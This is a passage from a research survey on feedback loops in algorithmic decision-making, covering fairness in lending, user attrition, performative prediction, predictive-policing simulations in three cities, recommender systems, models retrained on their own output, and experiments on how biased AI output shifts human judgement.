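Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. It rises while the bank is adding people who are likely enough to repay, then falls, crossing zero at an acceptance rate of 75% in this example. A bank interested only in profit would stop at 20%. Liu and colleagues proved that such a bank never lowers a group's average score if the ratio of the harm from a default to the gain from repayment is higher for the bank than for the borrower. Here the ratio is 4 to 1 for the bank and 2 to 1 for the borrower.

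Suppose there is also an advantaged group B, in which 80% of applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and the others have a 50% chance. The bank would like to accept 80% of the group. If a fairness rule requires equal acceptance rates and group A makes up a tenth of all applicants, the most profitable common rate is 80%, because a lower one would make the bank turn down too many good applicants in group B. So the bank lends to people in group A who have a 40% chance of repaying, and group A's average score falls by 3 points. Without the rule, it would have risen by 10.5.

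The effect depends on group A's share of applicants because the bank weighs its losses in A against its profits in B. If A made up a third of applicants, the bank would choose a common rate of 60%, and A's average would rise by 9 points. The effect also depends on the fairness measure. An equal-opportunity rule equalises acceptance rates only among people who would repay. Under this rule, with A at a tenth of applicants, the bank would accept about 74% of A, and A's average would rise by 0.8 points.

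Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When they assumed that the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, equal acceptance rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When they assumed ten times as much, equal acceptance rates did not lower it, because the bank was more cautious with everyone. Equal opportunity and plain profit-seeking did not lower the average in either case. But Liu and colleagues also found settings in which equal opportunity does harm while equal acceptance helps, and equal opportunity can give the disadvantaged group fewer loans than a bank with no fairness rule would.

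A rule can also widen the gap between groups without lowering either group's average. In the example, the bank with no fairness rule raises group A's average score by 10.5 points and group B's by 51, so A falls another 40.5 points behind. Liu and colleagues' standard does not count this as "active harm" because A's average still rises.

The model assumes that refusals do not harm applicants and that the bank knows each group's true chances of repaying. Both assumptions make generous lending look worse than it may be. If the bank underestimates group A's chances, it starts out lending too little, and a rule that makes it lend more is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues also suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average score within a limit on lost profit, instead of using equality rules. In the example, the bank would then ideally lend only to the 90% and 70% bands. This approach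 requires a reliable forecast of how loans affect borrowers, which is harder to get than a count of acceptances.

### When badly served users leave

People can also respond to a system by abandoning it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe this with one equation for each group:

users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers.

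The share of a group's users who stay falls as the system's errors for that group grow. After each round, the developer refits the system to minimise the average error over its current users, so a larger group has more influence on the result.

In the simplest example, one group needs the answer +1 and the other needs −1, but the system must give everyone the same number. The error is the squared distance between that number and the answer a user needs, and a share e^(−error) of users stays. If the groups are equally large, the best number is 0, so both groups have an error of 1 and keep 37% of their users. This balance could in principle last forever.

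If by chance the +1 group is above its balanced size by a small fraction d, and the other group is below it by the same fraction, the best number moves from 0 to d. The error for the +1 group falls to about 1 − 2d, and the share of its users who stay rises to about 0.37 × (1 + 2d). Multiplying this share by the group's size, 1 + d, gives an excess in the next round of about 0.37 × 3d, or 1.10d, so the imbalance grows by about 10% a round. Eventually the system gives almost exactly +1, and only 2% of users who need −1 stay after each round. Newcomers keep their group from disappearing, but its share of the total approaches zero.

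This result depends on how users behave. If they are less patient, so that only a fraction e^(−2 × error) of them stay, the same calculation gives 0.68d instead of 1.10d, and the imbalance shrinks. Most users in each round are then newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from both groups and restore the balance. These equal arrivals are an assumption of the model. If people in one group stopped trying the service after hearing that it worked badly for their group, the balance would be harder to restore.

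Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a more realistic task, in which a program sorts cases into two classes. Each group started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 newcomers a round, and the program was about equally accurate for both at first. Random fluctuations were enough to end this equality. After 500 rounds, almost all the data came from one group, and the program performed poorly for the other.

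The proposed remedy is to minimise the error under the worst plausible reweighting of the users. In practice, the developer ignores users for whom the model's errors are small and gives extra weight to those for whom they are large. The developer doesn't need to know which group each user belongs to, only the smallest share of users that a group might make up. In the simulation, this kept accuracy for the worse-served group at about 80%.

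Hashimoto and colleagues tested part of the loop on people, using programs that suggest the next word as someone types. They trained ten versions on tweets with different shares of African-American English, half with the usual method and half with their own. About 1,000 online workers each retyped ten tweets in either African-American or standard American English, then said whether they would keep using the program. With the new method, the median share who would continue rose from 70% to 85% for African-American English tweets, with slightly worse results for standard American English. This is evidence that better suggestions make people more willing to stay. But the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were typing, nobody left the program during the study, and the researchers calculated the later rounds from the survey answers. They also advise against using the method for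 loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people with the largest errors may not be the people who suffer discrimination.

### Performative prediction

Standard machine learning assumes that the data come from a source that the model does not affect. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, replaced this assumption with a general description of models that change their own data. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The induced distribution D(θ) describes the features and outcomes that people have once model θ is in use. Two kinds of model are then of special interest:

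- A performatively stable model has the lowest average error of all models on the data that it induces itself. Retraining it on those data gives back the same model.
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model faces the data that it induces. Finding one requires knowing how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed.

The following example shows the difference by adding numbers to a case that Perdomo and colleagues analyse. Two groups of equal size apply for loans. Without any predictions, 70% of group A and 30% of group B would repay. The model predicts a repayment rate θ percentage points above 50% for A and θ points below 50% for B. The lender charges more interest to people the model rates as risky. This pricing raises A's actual repayment rate to (70 + θ/5)% and lowers B's to (30 − θ/5)%.

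A model fitted to the original data has θ = 20. Once the lender uses it, repayment moves to 74% in A and 26% in B, so retraining gives θ = 24. The next round gives 24.8, and θ eventually converges to 25. At that stable point, the model correctly predicts that 75% of A and 25% of B will repay.

The model has nevertheless widened the gap from 40 points to 50. A stable point can be unfair, because stability requires only that predictions match the outcomes they help to produce, however much those outcomes differ between groups. The low-training equilibrium in Coate and Loury's model is also stable in this sense. In the model of departing users, retraining would also leave the balanced state unchanged, but any small disturbance sends the system towards a state that serves one group badly.

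Minimising error directly would make the gap even wider. The optimal model in this example has θ = 33.3, with actual repayment rates of about 77% and 23%. It overstates the difference between the groups, predicting 83% and 17%, but its average squared error is lower than the stable model's because repayment is easier to predict when rates are closer to 0% or 100%. A developer who aims only for accuracy can therefore have a reason to push people's repayment rates towards those extremes.

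The same mathematics gives a narrower gap if people's response runs in the opposite direction, making predictions self-defeating. Suppose the lender responds to a high predicted risk with debt advice, and this moves repayment rates towards 50% by a fifth of θ. Retraining then settles at θ = 16.7, and the gap narrows from 40 points to 33.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

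ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the population, or how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The earth mover's distance measures this movement as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, as if both were piles of earth. γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, which reflects how clearly the best model stands out from similar ones. β limits how abruptly the slope of the error function changes when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the lending example the factor is one-fifth, so the distance fell from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

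If people respond too strongly, retraining may never settle. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 0.5, and 1 whenever it predicts less. With each retraining, the model's prediction switches between 0 and 1, and this continues forever. Similarly, drivers might crowd onto whichever road an app has just described as empty. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any one of the theorem's assumptions fails.

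More recent methods don't need this condition. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo showed that a developer can get close to stability, however the population responds, by choosing at random among the successive models that a learning method produces. The method must perform almost as well over time as the best single model chosen in hindsight.

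Retraining can converge to a model that is bad even for the developer. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a problem whose only stable point is the worst possible model when each model is judged on the data it induces. Retraining reliably converges to that model if ε, which measures how strongly people respond to the model, is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable and optimal models are close together under certain conditions, but how close depends on ε, so the result is reassuring only when people respond weakly.

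The framework also assumes that the population depends only on the current model. Under this assumption, a lender that uses the same model in two years faces the same distribution of applicants both times. This may be reasonable when people adjust their applications to the latest rules, but it is less reasonable for credit histories and user numbers, which also depend on earlier decisions.

### When the fairer policy is better for both sides

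Lenders normally compare policies on past data, where a fairer policy usually earns less. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked whether this trade-off still holds after each policy's decisions have changed the population. They took the policy that performed best on past data for each weight on fairness, from 0 (only the lender's losses count) to 1 (only fairness counts). They then used each policy for one round of decisions, updated people's scores as in Liu and colleagues' model, and applied the same policy again.

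The argument depends on applicants at the lender's break-even point. If the lender earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 5 from a default, it breaks even on someone with a five-in-six chance of repaying. If this person repays, their chance of repaying the next loan might rise to 90%, which would make that loan worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to the lender. If they default, their score falls and the lender can refuse them next time. The expected future gain from accepting them is therefore 5/6 × 0.4, or about 0.33. If the lender refuses them the first time, they come back with the same score or a lower one, and the lender can again expect no gain from lending to them.

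A lender that looks only at past data misses this gain and sets its threshold too high. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that, under one main condition, this makes every fairness weight below a certain level "dominated", which means that some fairer policy is at least as good for the lender and for fairness, and better on at least one of the two. The condition is that accepting someone from the disadvantaged group at the break-even point must leave them, on average, in a state that costs the lender less than refusing them would.

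This result holds for Rawlsian fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, which aims to reduce the burden on the worst-off group. If only refusals of people who would have repaid count as a burden, the result also requires that refusal not lower scores by more than default does. A Rawlsian policy never lowers any group's acceptance rate. Egalitarian fairness aims to shrink the gap between groups, which a lender can do partly by refusing more people from the advantaged group. The result then requires two more conditions: the lender must gain more from the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged one, and the disadvantaged group must not end up better off than the other.

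The difference was large when Valdrighi and colleagues applied the model to American credit scores. In their sample, 88% of people were white and 12% were Black. With Rawlsian fairness, a moderate weight lowered the threshold for Black applicants, left the one for white applicants almost unchanged, and reduced the lender's later losses. With egalitarian fairness, the threshold for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700 at a weight near 0.4. The lender lost so much business from the majority that it did best by ignoring fairness. The case for Rawlsian fairness grew stronger when repayment raised scores by more:

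| Points gained for repayment (150 lost for default) | Fairness weights that are dominated | Threshold for Black applicants at the lowest weight not dominated (655 if the lender ignores fairness) |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | Below 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | Below 0.27 | 550 |

These comparisons count the lender's losses only after the population has changed, so they leave out its losses on the first round of riskier loans. Those losses are negligible for a tiny cut in the threshold but may not be for a cut from 655 to 580. The model also has only one lender. In a competitive market, a borrower who has built up a good record can get the next, profitable loan from another bank.

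The fairness measure in these runs counts only how many applicants the lender refuses, so it doesn't show whether the new borrowers benefit. If repaying adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150, a loan still raises scores on average only for people whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds. The lender breaks even at 83%, so it can lower its threshold somewhat before loans start to reduce the new borrowers' expected scores. The runs also assume that a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 50 points, which Liu and colleagues' model does not. On that assumption, a loan leaves people with a higher expected score than a refusal does if their chance of repaying is above 44%. Lending to people between 44% and two-thirds can therefore look better than refusing them, even though it lowers their scores on average.

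A lender that judges its policy by accuracy, counting the refusal of someone who would have repaid as an error, can appear to do better because its applicants have become less likely to repay. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of repaying, and a default would reduce that to 20%. If the lender refuses them now and again next time, the second refusal has a 50% chance of being an error. If it accepts them now, half the time they repay, and the next decision still has a 50% chance of being an error. The other half of the time they default, and refusing them next time has only a 20% chance of being an error. Accepting them now therefore reduces the average chance of error in the second decision from 50% to 35%, although the loan could only leave this person as they were or worse off.

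Valdrighi and colleagues confirmed this in an extreme test in which scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the weight on fairness increased from zero, the lender accepted more Black applicants, their average chance of repaying fell, and the lender's measured accuracy improved. When the researchers counted only profits and losses on actual loans, the lender never gained from the decline in repayment chances. Improved accuracy after deployment is therefore weak evidence that a system benefits people.

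### The price of fairness in the short and long run

Valdrighi and colleagues looked one round ahead, while Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, compared a single round with many. They define the price of fairness as the largest share of its maximum profit that a lender could have to give up to satisfy a fairness rule. Their rule limits the gap between the two groups' average scores after the lender's decisions.

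In a single round, the share of profit lost to the rule can approach 100% as the permitted gap approaches zero, even if the groups are almost identical. For example, the groups may differ only in a small number of people in group A, who are also the only profitable applicants. Lending to them raises A's average score and breaks the rule, so the lender must either refuse them or make loss-making loans in group B until the averages match. Either choice reduces a profit that was already small.

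Over many rounds, the lender can earn back those losses. Jabbari and Wang study policies that lend to people whose scores should rise on average, even if the loans lose money at first. In the earlier example, these people would include the applicants with a 70% chance of repaying. Their scores tend to rise until lending to them becomes profitable. Given enough rounds, the gap between the groups shrinks and the price of fairness falls to nearly zero.

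The proof requires strong assumptions. If scores change after every loan, the people who receive loans must almost never default, and their chance of defaulting must fall by at least two-thirds with each rise in score. Applicants with a 70% chance of repaying fall far short of this. Much weaker assumptions are enough if the lender can make several loans to the same person before their score changes, because good and bad luck then tend to cancel out. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, the strict assumptions did not hold, but the investment policy still produced a smaller gap and a higher total profit than a policy that maximised profit in each round.

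Neither version helps people whose scores a loan would be expected to lower, because they never receive one. The guarantee applies only if the fairness rule allows whatever gap remains between the groups as a result. The convergence also depends on the scale having a maximum, since the other group catches up once most of the leading group has reached the top score. Income and wealth have no maximum, so the same investment policy could make both groups richer while widening the gap between them.

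## Simulations on real data

The models in the last two sections have two districts, or two groups with a few kinds of applicant, to keep them simple enough for proofs. Simulations don't have to be that simple, so researchers can use the map of a real city, its police records and the published formula of a commercial program. They can then estimate how large an effect would be after a year of use, whereas many theorems describe only the eventual outcome. But they still have to assume how much crime occurs, including unrecorded crime, and how people respond to decisions.

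### Drug policing in Oakland

Police records show only where officers found drug crime, so *To predict and serve?* (Kristian Lum and William Isaac, 2016) maps drug use in Oakland, California, separately. The map combines a national health survey with a synthetic population, a list of invented residents that matches the census. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city's residents, but in the police records, two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

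Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published formula on the police records for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged places that the records already over-represented. Black residents would have received targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups. This result does not involve a feedback loop, because the simulated patrols did not change the records.

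In a second run, patrols found 20% more crime wherever the program sent them, and the extra crimes were fed back into the program. Compared with an identical program without the extra crimes, it predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already flagged. The comparison isolates the effect of the feedback loop, but the 20% is an assumption, and the number of crimes it adds depends on how it is interpreted. If a square has 10 recorded crimes a year and the program flags it every day, a 20% increase brings the total to 12. However, Isaac's dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018), describes the rule as a 20% chance each day of discovering additional crimes. That would add at least 73 crimes a year on average, regardless of how much crime the square already had.

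The Markup (2021), a news organisation, noted that the study did not use any predictions that PredPol had issued. The company also said that it did not forecast drug crime or use arrest data. Lum replied to such criticisms in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She and Isaac chose drug crime because the health survey gave them an independent measure of it. Their records also included incidents that did not lead to an arrest. She answered the objection that people do not always use drugs at home by saying that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, often in private homes. Isaac added that a PredPol lobbyist had listed drug crime among the company's predictions in emails to the San Francisco police in 2012 and 2013.

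The Oakland study shows what the formula would do with one city's drug records, but it did not examine the formula's use by any police force. Lum argued that reports from the public would cause the same problem if some neighbourhoods reported a larger share of their crime than others.

### Victims' reports in Bogotá

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested that argument with a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. Across the city's 19 urban districts, the share of residents who had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 ranged from 5% to 18%. The share of victims who told the police ranged from 13% to 33%.

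These differences can reverse the apparent ranking of two districts. In Usaquén, 18% of residents were victims of crime and 13% of those victims reported it, which gives 2.3 reports per 100 residents. In Kennedy, 13% were victims and 28% of them reported it, which gives 3.6. Kennedy therefore looked more dangerous in police reports, although it had fewer victims per resident.

Akpinar and colleagues generated six years of artificial crimes that matched the survey's victimisation rates, then deleted crimes at random to match each district's reporting rate. They trained a program similar to PredPol on about four years of these data. For each of the next 189 days, it chose the 50 square kilometres with the highest predicted crime, about 6% of the city. They repeated the whole procedure 50 times.

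A program given data on every crime predicted about the right number of hot spots in each district. When given only reported crimes, it predicted 20% of the hot spots it should have in Usaquén and 126% in Kennedy. The minimum amount of crime for a square kilometre to be predicted as a hot spot was 2.7 times as high in Rafael Uribe Uribe, a district with low crime reporting, as in Kennedy. A much simpler program that used a moving average of past crimes in each square had similar errors.

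Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate to correct for underreporting brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but often put them in the wrong places. In Usaquén, the correction counts each reported crime as 7.7 crimes, so a square where two victims happened to call the police can rank above one where more crimes occurred but nobody called. Choosing the right squares would require a reporting rate for each one, which no survey is large enough to provide. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) groups areas with similar crime records and flags those whose reporting pattern differs from the rest of their group, without trying to estimate the missing crimes.

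The errors in Bogotá did not follow class lines. Usaquén is one of the city's wealthiest districts, while Kennedy is working-class and poor. Patrols in the simulation neither found nor deterred crime, so there was no feedback loop. The simulation shows that a program can misdirect patrols in a single step, even without arrest data, but not whether the error would grow.

### Baltimore and ordinary hot-spot policing

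Neither study compared predictive policing with what police would otherwise do. The usual alternative is hot-spot policing, in which officers go where crime has recently clustered. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using crime records from Baltimore, Maryland. It represented hot-spot policing with a method that builds a map by spreading each past crime over the surrounding area and adding up the results. One version used the last month of records, and the other used a longer history, as PredPol does.

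The simulation ran for 300 days from January 2019. Each morning, a program assigned officers to neighbourhoods. Each officer there had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime that day, so two officers together had a 75% chance, and crimes in neighbourhoods without officers went undetected. The next day's program received data only on the detected crimes or, in half of the runs, also on a random 40% of all crimes, which represented reports from the public. Semsar and colleagues also varied the number of officers (40 or 400) and the type of crime (all crimes or only aggravated assault), and ran each of the eight combinations 20 times.

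Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings. In five, it had the smallest difference between the average shares of police that majority-Black and majority-White neighbourhoods received. When the researchers compared each neighbourhood's share of police with its share of crime, PredPol had the smallest racial gap in six settings. But its results also deteriorated in more settings than those of the hot-spot methods:

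| Settings (out of 8) in which the measure worsened over time | PredPol | Hot spots, one month of records | Hot spots, longer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Inequality also usually grew faster under PredPol, though the racial gap in police share changed fastest under the one-month hot-spot method. By the last day, the hot-spot method that used longer records was the most accurate in six settings. A city that tested the programs for only a few weeks could therefore choose one that would do worse after a few years.

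A shrinking gap can also be misleading. Suppose Black neighbourhoods start with 3 percentage points more police than White ones, and the program changes the difference by 1 point in the direction of White neighbourhoods every 100 days. The gap closes on day 300, when the simulation ends, but would open in the other direction if the simulation continued. In every setting where a racial gap narrowed, the program was moving towards the group that had received less attention at the start.

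That shift was often towards White neighbourhoods when PredPol used all crime records. Most of the neighbourhoods it most often over-policed relative to their crime were White, including Canton and Mount Vernon. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, the shift was towards Black neighbourhoods instead. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations.

These trends may not all be due to feedback, because the real pattern of crime also changed during the 300 days. None of the eight settings gave the program data on every crime regardless of where patrols went, so there is no version without feedback for comparison. The simulation also gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, which the Bogotá survey suggests is unrealistic, and it left out deterrence.

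### Why the cities differ

| | Oakland | Bogotá | Baltimore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of crime | Drug offences | Crimes against survey respondents | All recorded crimes, or aggravated assaults |
| Source for true crime | Health survey | Victim survey | Police records |
| Effect of patrols on the data | Only in the second run | None | Patrols determine which crimes are detected |
| Places that get too many patrols | Largely non-white and low-income areas | Districts where more victims report crime | Mostly Black areas for assaults, mostly White areas for all crimes under PredPol |

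The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured over-policing against different standards. Semsar and colleagues treated Baltimore's police records as a complete list of crimes. If Lum and Isaac had done that in Oakland, the 200-fold difference in drug arrests would have counted as a real difference in drug crime, and heavy patrols in the areas with more arrests would have looked proportionate. The Baltimore study can therefore detect distortions that a program adds to the records, but not those already in them.

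The same program can also select different neighbourhoods depending on the type of crime in the records it uses. Drug records depend more on where officers look than burglary records do, and burglaries and assaults happen in different places.

Researchers disagree about whether such errors come from the data or from the model. Akpinar and colleagues blamed the data because two Bogotá programs made similar mistakes with the same reports, and Lum expected any reasonable model to behave like PredPol in Oakland. But both Bogotá programs predict crime from a weighted average of earlier crimes nearby, so a very different model might still do better.

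According to Semsar and colleagues, Chapman and others argued in 2022 that the assumptions behind PredPol's formula were to blame. Chapman's group ran the formula on artificial crimes scattered at random and sent police to the ten highest-ranked areas. After 48 days, clear hot spots had appeared where none existed. Semsar and colleagues object that having only enough police for ten areas could explain this result. The hot spots also disappeared when Chapman's group removed the feedback, a change that affected the program's data but not its formula.

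In Baltimore, changing either the program or the records changed the outcome, so Semsar and colleagues conclude that both matter. A feedback loop makes their effects harder to separate, because the program's decisions partly determine its data, so it is more useful to ask which change would help. In Bogotá, switching to a similar program would not help, because it would also lack data on unreported crimes. In the city with random crime, using data that did not depend on patrols would have been enough.

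### Recommender systems

Programs that recommend videos or products also produce some of their own data. In the simulation by Pagan and colleagues, one group shrank because its members left the platform. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a similar loop for people who stay. If a program predicts a group's preferences less accurately, its recommendations are less relevant and the group clicks less, which leaves the program with less data about what the group likes.

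Content creators face another feedback loop. Suppose two videos are equally good, and half the people shown either one click on it. The program puts the video with more clicks at the top of the page, where it gets 90% of the views. After 1,000 views in total, the top video has about 450 clicks and the other about 50, so a program that counts clicks will rate the first as nine times as popular.

Dividing clicks by views would correct the estimate, but exposure would remain unequal because one video must still be at the top. De Pasquale and colleagues similarly point out that rankings based on perfectly accurate predictions can still give people very unequal exposure. They also warn that a one-time fairness intervention may fail because the feedback loop continues. In the example, swapping the two videos for a day would change little, but alternating them would keep their exposure equal.

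### Models trained on their own output

Models that generate text or images now produce much of the data that later models are trained on. Training on this output can remove a small group from the data by chance. If 2% of a model's images show a certain group, a random sample of 100 images has a 13% chance of containing none of them. A new model trained only on that sample would not learn to depict the group, nor would later models trained only on its output. Such losses are rarer with larger samples.

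In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) simulated chains of models in which each model learned from the output of the one before. In some chains, image generators learned from their predecessors' images. In others, the source of the images stayed the same, but each classifier learned from its predecessor's labels. Both kinds of chain harmed minority groups disproportionately, even when the original data were unbiased. In an experiment that combined the two processes on photographs of celebrities, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared completely.

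Wyllie and colleagues also tested a remedy that selects training examples so that combinations of group and label are fairly represented. It reduced the unfairness, but it can only select from the examples that remain, so developers would have to start using it before a group disappears from the data.

Whether a bias grows also depends on how a model turns probabilities into output. Suppose 70% of the nurses in the training data are women. A model that reproduces this proportion will make about 70% of its fictional nurses women, and the next model trained on its output will learn the same bias, whereas a model that always chooses the more likely option will make all of them women. Taori and Hashimoto's *Data Feedback Loops* (2023) similarly found that amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

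Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, looked for such growth in a small language model. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. Then, in each of five rounds, the model wrote new biographies and was trained on them. After each round, the researchers tested whether it could identify the occupations in unseen human biographies, and calculated an index of the gap between its success on men's biographies and on women's.

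When the model wrote its biographies by continuing the openings of human ones, the index rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round and to 19.4 after five. The model's score on a general-knowledge test hardly changed in the first round, from 42.1% to 42.0%, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the early increase in the index. By the fifth round, the score had dropped to 32.1%.

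When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the index peaked at 18.8 in the second round and was back to 13.5 by the fifth. It probably fell because the model was guessing more, which produces equally many mistakes about men and women, rather than because the model had become fair. By the fifth round, its general-knowledge score was 24.6%, about what guessing would achieve, and it was also worse at identifying occupations.

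The evidence for steady amplification is weaker than the evidence for an early rise. Other measures of bias also gave conflicting results. In the version with human openings, one index of social bias doubled over five rounds, while the model's preference for stereotyped sentences about gender rose in the first round and then fell below its starting level. The first round of training on human biographies raised the occupation index from 10.3 to 13.2, about as much as the first round on synthetic biographies did. For images, *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) describes hundreds of experiments and treats the effect of synthetic data on fairness as still under debate.

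### When discouraged applicants stop applying

Most of the lending models in the previous section have a fixed pool of applicants. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, built a simulator in which a lender's decisions also affect who applies. Its 12,000 men and 12,000 women have starting characteristics from a public income dataset, in which men are wealthier. People apply more often if their group is wealthier and has recently had more approvals. A repaid loan increases an applicant's wealth, while a default or a refusal leaves it unchanged.

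Palit and colleagues trained the lender's program by trial and error with several goals. One version of the program took account of how its decisions would change future applications. Its average results over ten runs included:

| Lender's goal | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth gain divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
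| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

The penalty for unequal opportunity hardly reduced the wealth gap. The lender soon approved creditworthy men and women at equal rates, and the penalty then stopped affecting its decisions. But men made four times as many applications. If the lender approves 80% of 400 applications from men and 80% of 100 from women, men get 320 loans and women get 80. Women gradually applied less, which the approval rates did not show because they cover only people who apply.

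A program that did not account for its effect on future applications did worse with most goals. It approved almost everyone and earned about 1.1 million, and men's wealth grew about ten times as fast as women's. Treating every applicant alike did not stop the initial difference from growing.

The penalty for unequal wealth worked better because it applied for as long as the gap lasted. It cost the lender about a third of its profit. With it, almost everyone eventually received a loan, whereas 15% to 26% of each group never did under the equal-opportunity goals. Another goal, which rewarded the lender for raising the poorer group's wealth, overshot, and women's wealth grew about ten times as fast as men's.

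Palit and colleagues conclude that lenders should judge long-term fairness by outcomes rather than decisions. Their simulator, Eutopia, makes that conclusion more likely because a default never makes a borrower poorer. In Liu and colleagues' model, defaults do harm borrowers, so lending to nearly everyone can hurt the people it is meant to help. Palit and colleagues also chose how strongly approvals encourage applications instead of estimating it from real behaviour. They report that in an earlier simulation with a fixed pool of applicants, equal opportunity caused long-term harm but pure profit-seeking did not. In Eutopia, both left a large wealth gap, so the choice between them depends partly on how real applicants respond to refusals.

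## Experiments on people who see biased output

Experiments can measure how people respond to a program's output, which simulations have to assume. This response can create a feedback loop because the people who use a system often produce its next training data. If a recruiter picks up a program's bias toward men, the recruiter's later choices will reflect that bias, and a model trained on those choices can learn it. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested one part of this loop, whether biased output changes people's beliefs and decisions.

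### A bias that passed through a model and back

Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a bias from people to a model and then to other people in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in total. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time.

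The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 judgements. On 300 new sets it answered "more sad" 65.3% of the time, a bias of 15 percentage points, compared with 3 in the human judgements. The same model trained on correct answers had a bias of only 1 point. The bias grew because the human answers were inconsistent, and only 63% of them were right. When the researchers switched 3% of the correct labels to "more sad", the model's bias stayed at 3 points. When they used random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", the model gave that answer every time. Nothing in the pictures predicted a random label, so the more common answer was always the best guess.

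Another 50 people first did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the next 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the model's answer and could then change theirs. The share of "more sad" among their first answers, given before they saw the model's answer for that set, rose from 50.7% in the first 50 trials to 61.4% in the last 50. The average over all 300 trials was 56.3%, which is 0.84 standard deviations above their level when working alone, a large effect by the usual standards of psychology. These people ended up more biased than the group whose judgements had trained the model, though less biased than the model itself.

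In a parallel chain, people took the model's place. Fifty participants studied answers from the first group and then judged new sets, answering "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly more than the first group. The people who then saw their answers did not become measurably more biased. Glickman and Sharot also ran both versions with false labels, telling participants that the model was a person or that the people were a model:

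| Source of the answers | Source that participants believed in | "More sad" in the last 50 trials | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | 61.4% | 33% |
| Model | Person | 55.3% | 17% |
| People | Model | 54.6% | 32% |
| People | Person | No significant rise (51.5% over all trials) | 11% |

The model's answers influenced participants more when they knew the answers came from a model. But even the mildly biased human answers shifted participants' judgement when they were labelled as the model's. The difference between the two chains is therefore due partly to what people believe about machines and partly to the larger bias in the model's answers.

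People learned from accurate output too. In a second experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen went from left to right. They worked in turn with a program that was always correct, one that overstated the figure by 25 percentage points on average, and one with large random errors. The biased program raised participants' average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points, while the correct one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the correct program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had equal influence compared with how participants did alone. Working with a model that is less biased than its users could therefore reduce the users' bias.

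### Pictures of people at work

Besides judgements about dots and sad faces, Glickman and Sharot studied bias involving social groups. They asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, only 44% of financial managers are men of any race.

In the experiment that followed, 100 people saw six faces on each trial, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. One group then viewed the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. The share of their choices that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that viewed abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between these changes, about 7 points, is a moderate effect (0.46 standard deviations),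 but it is small compared with the gap between people's initial choices and the 85% share of White men in the pictures.

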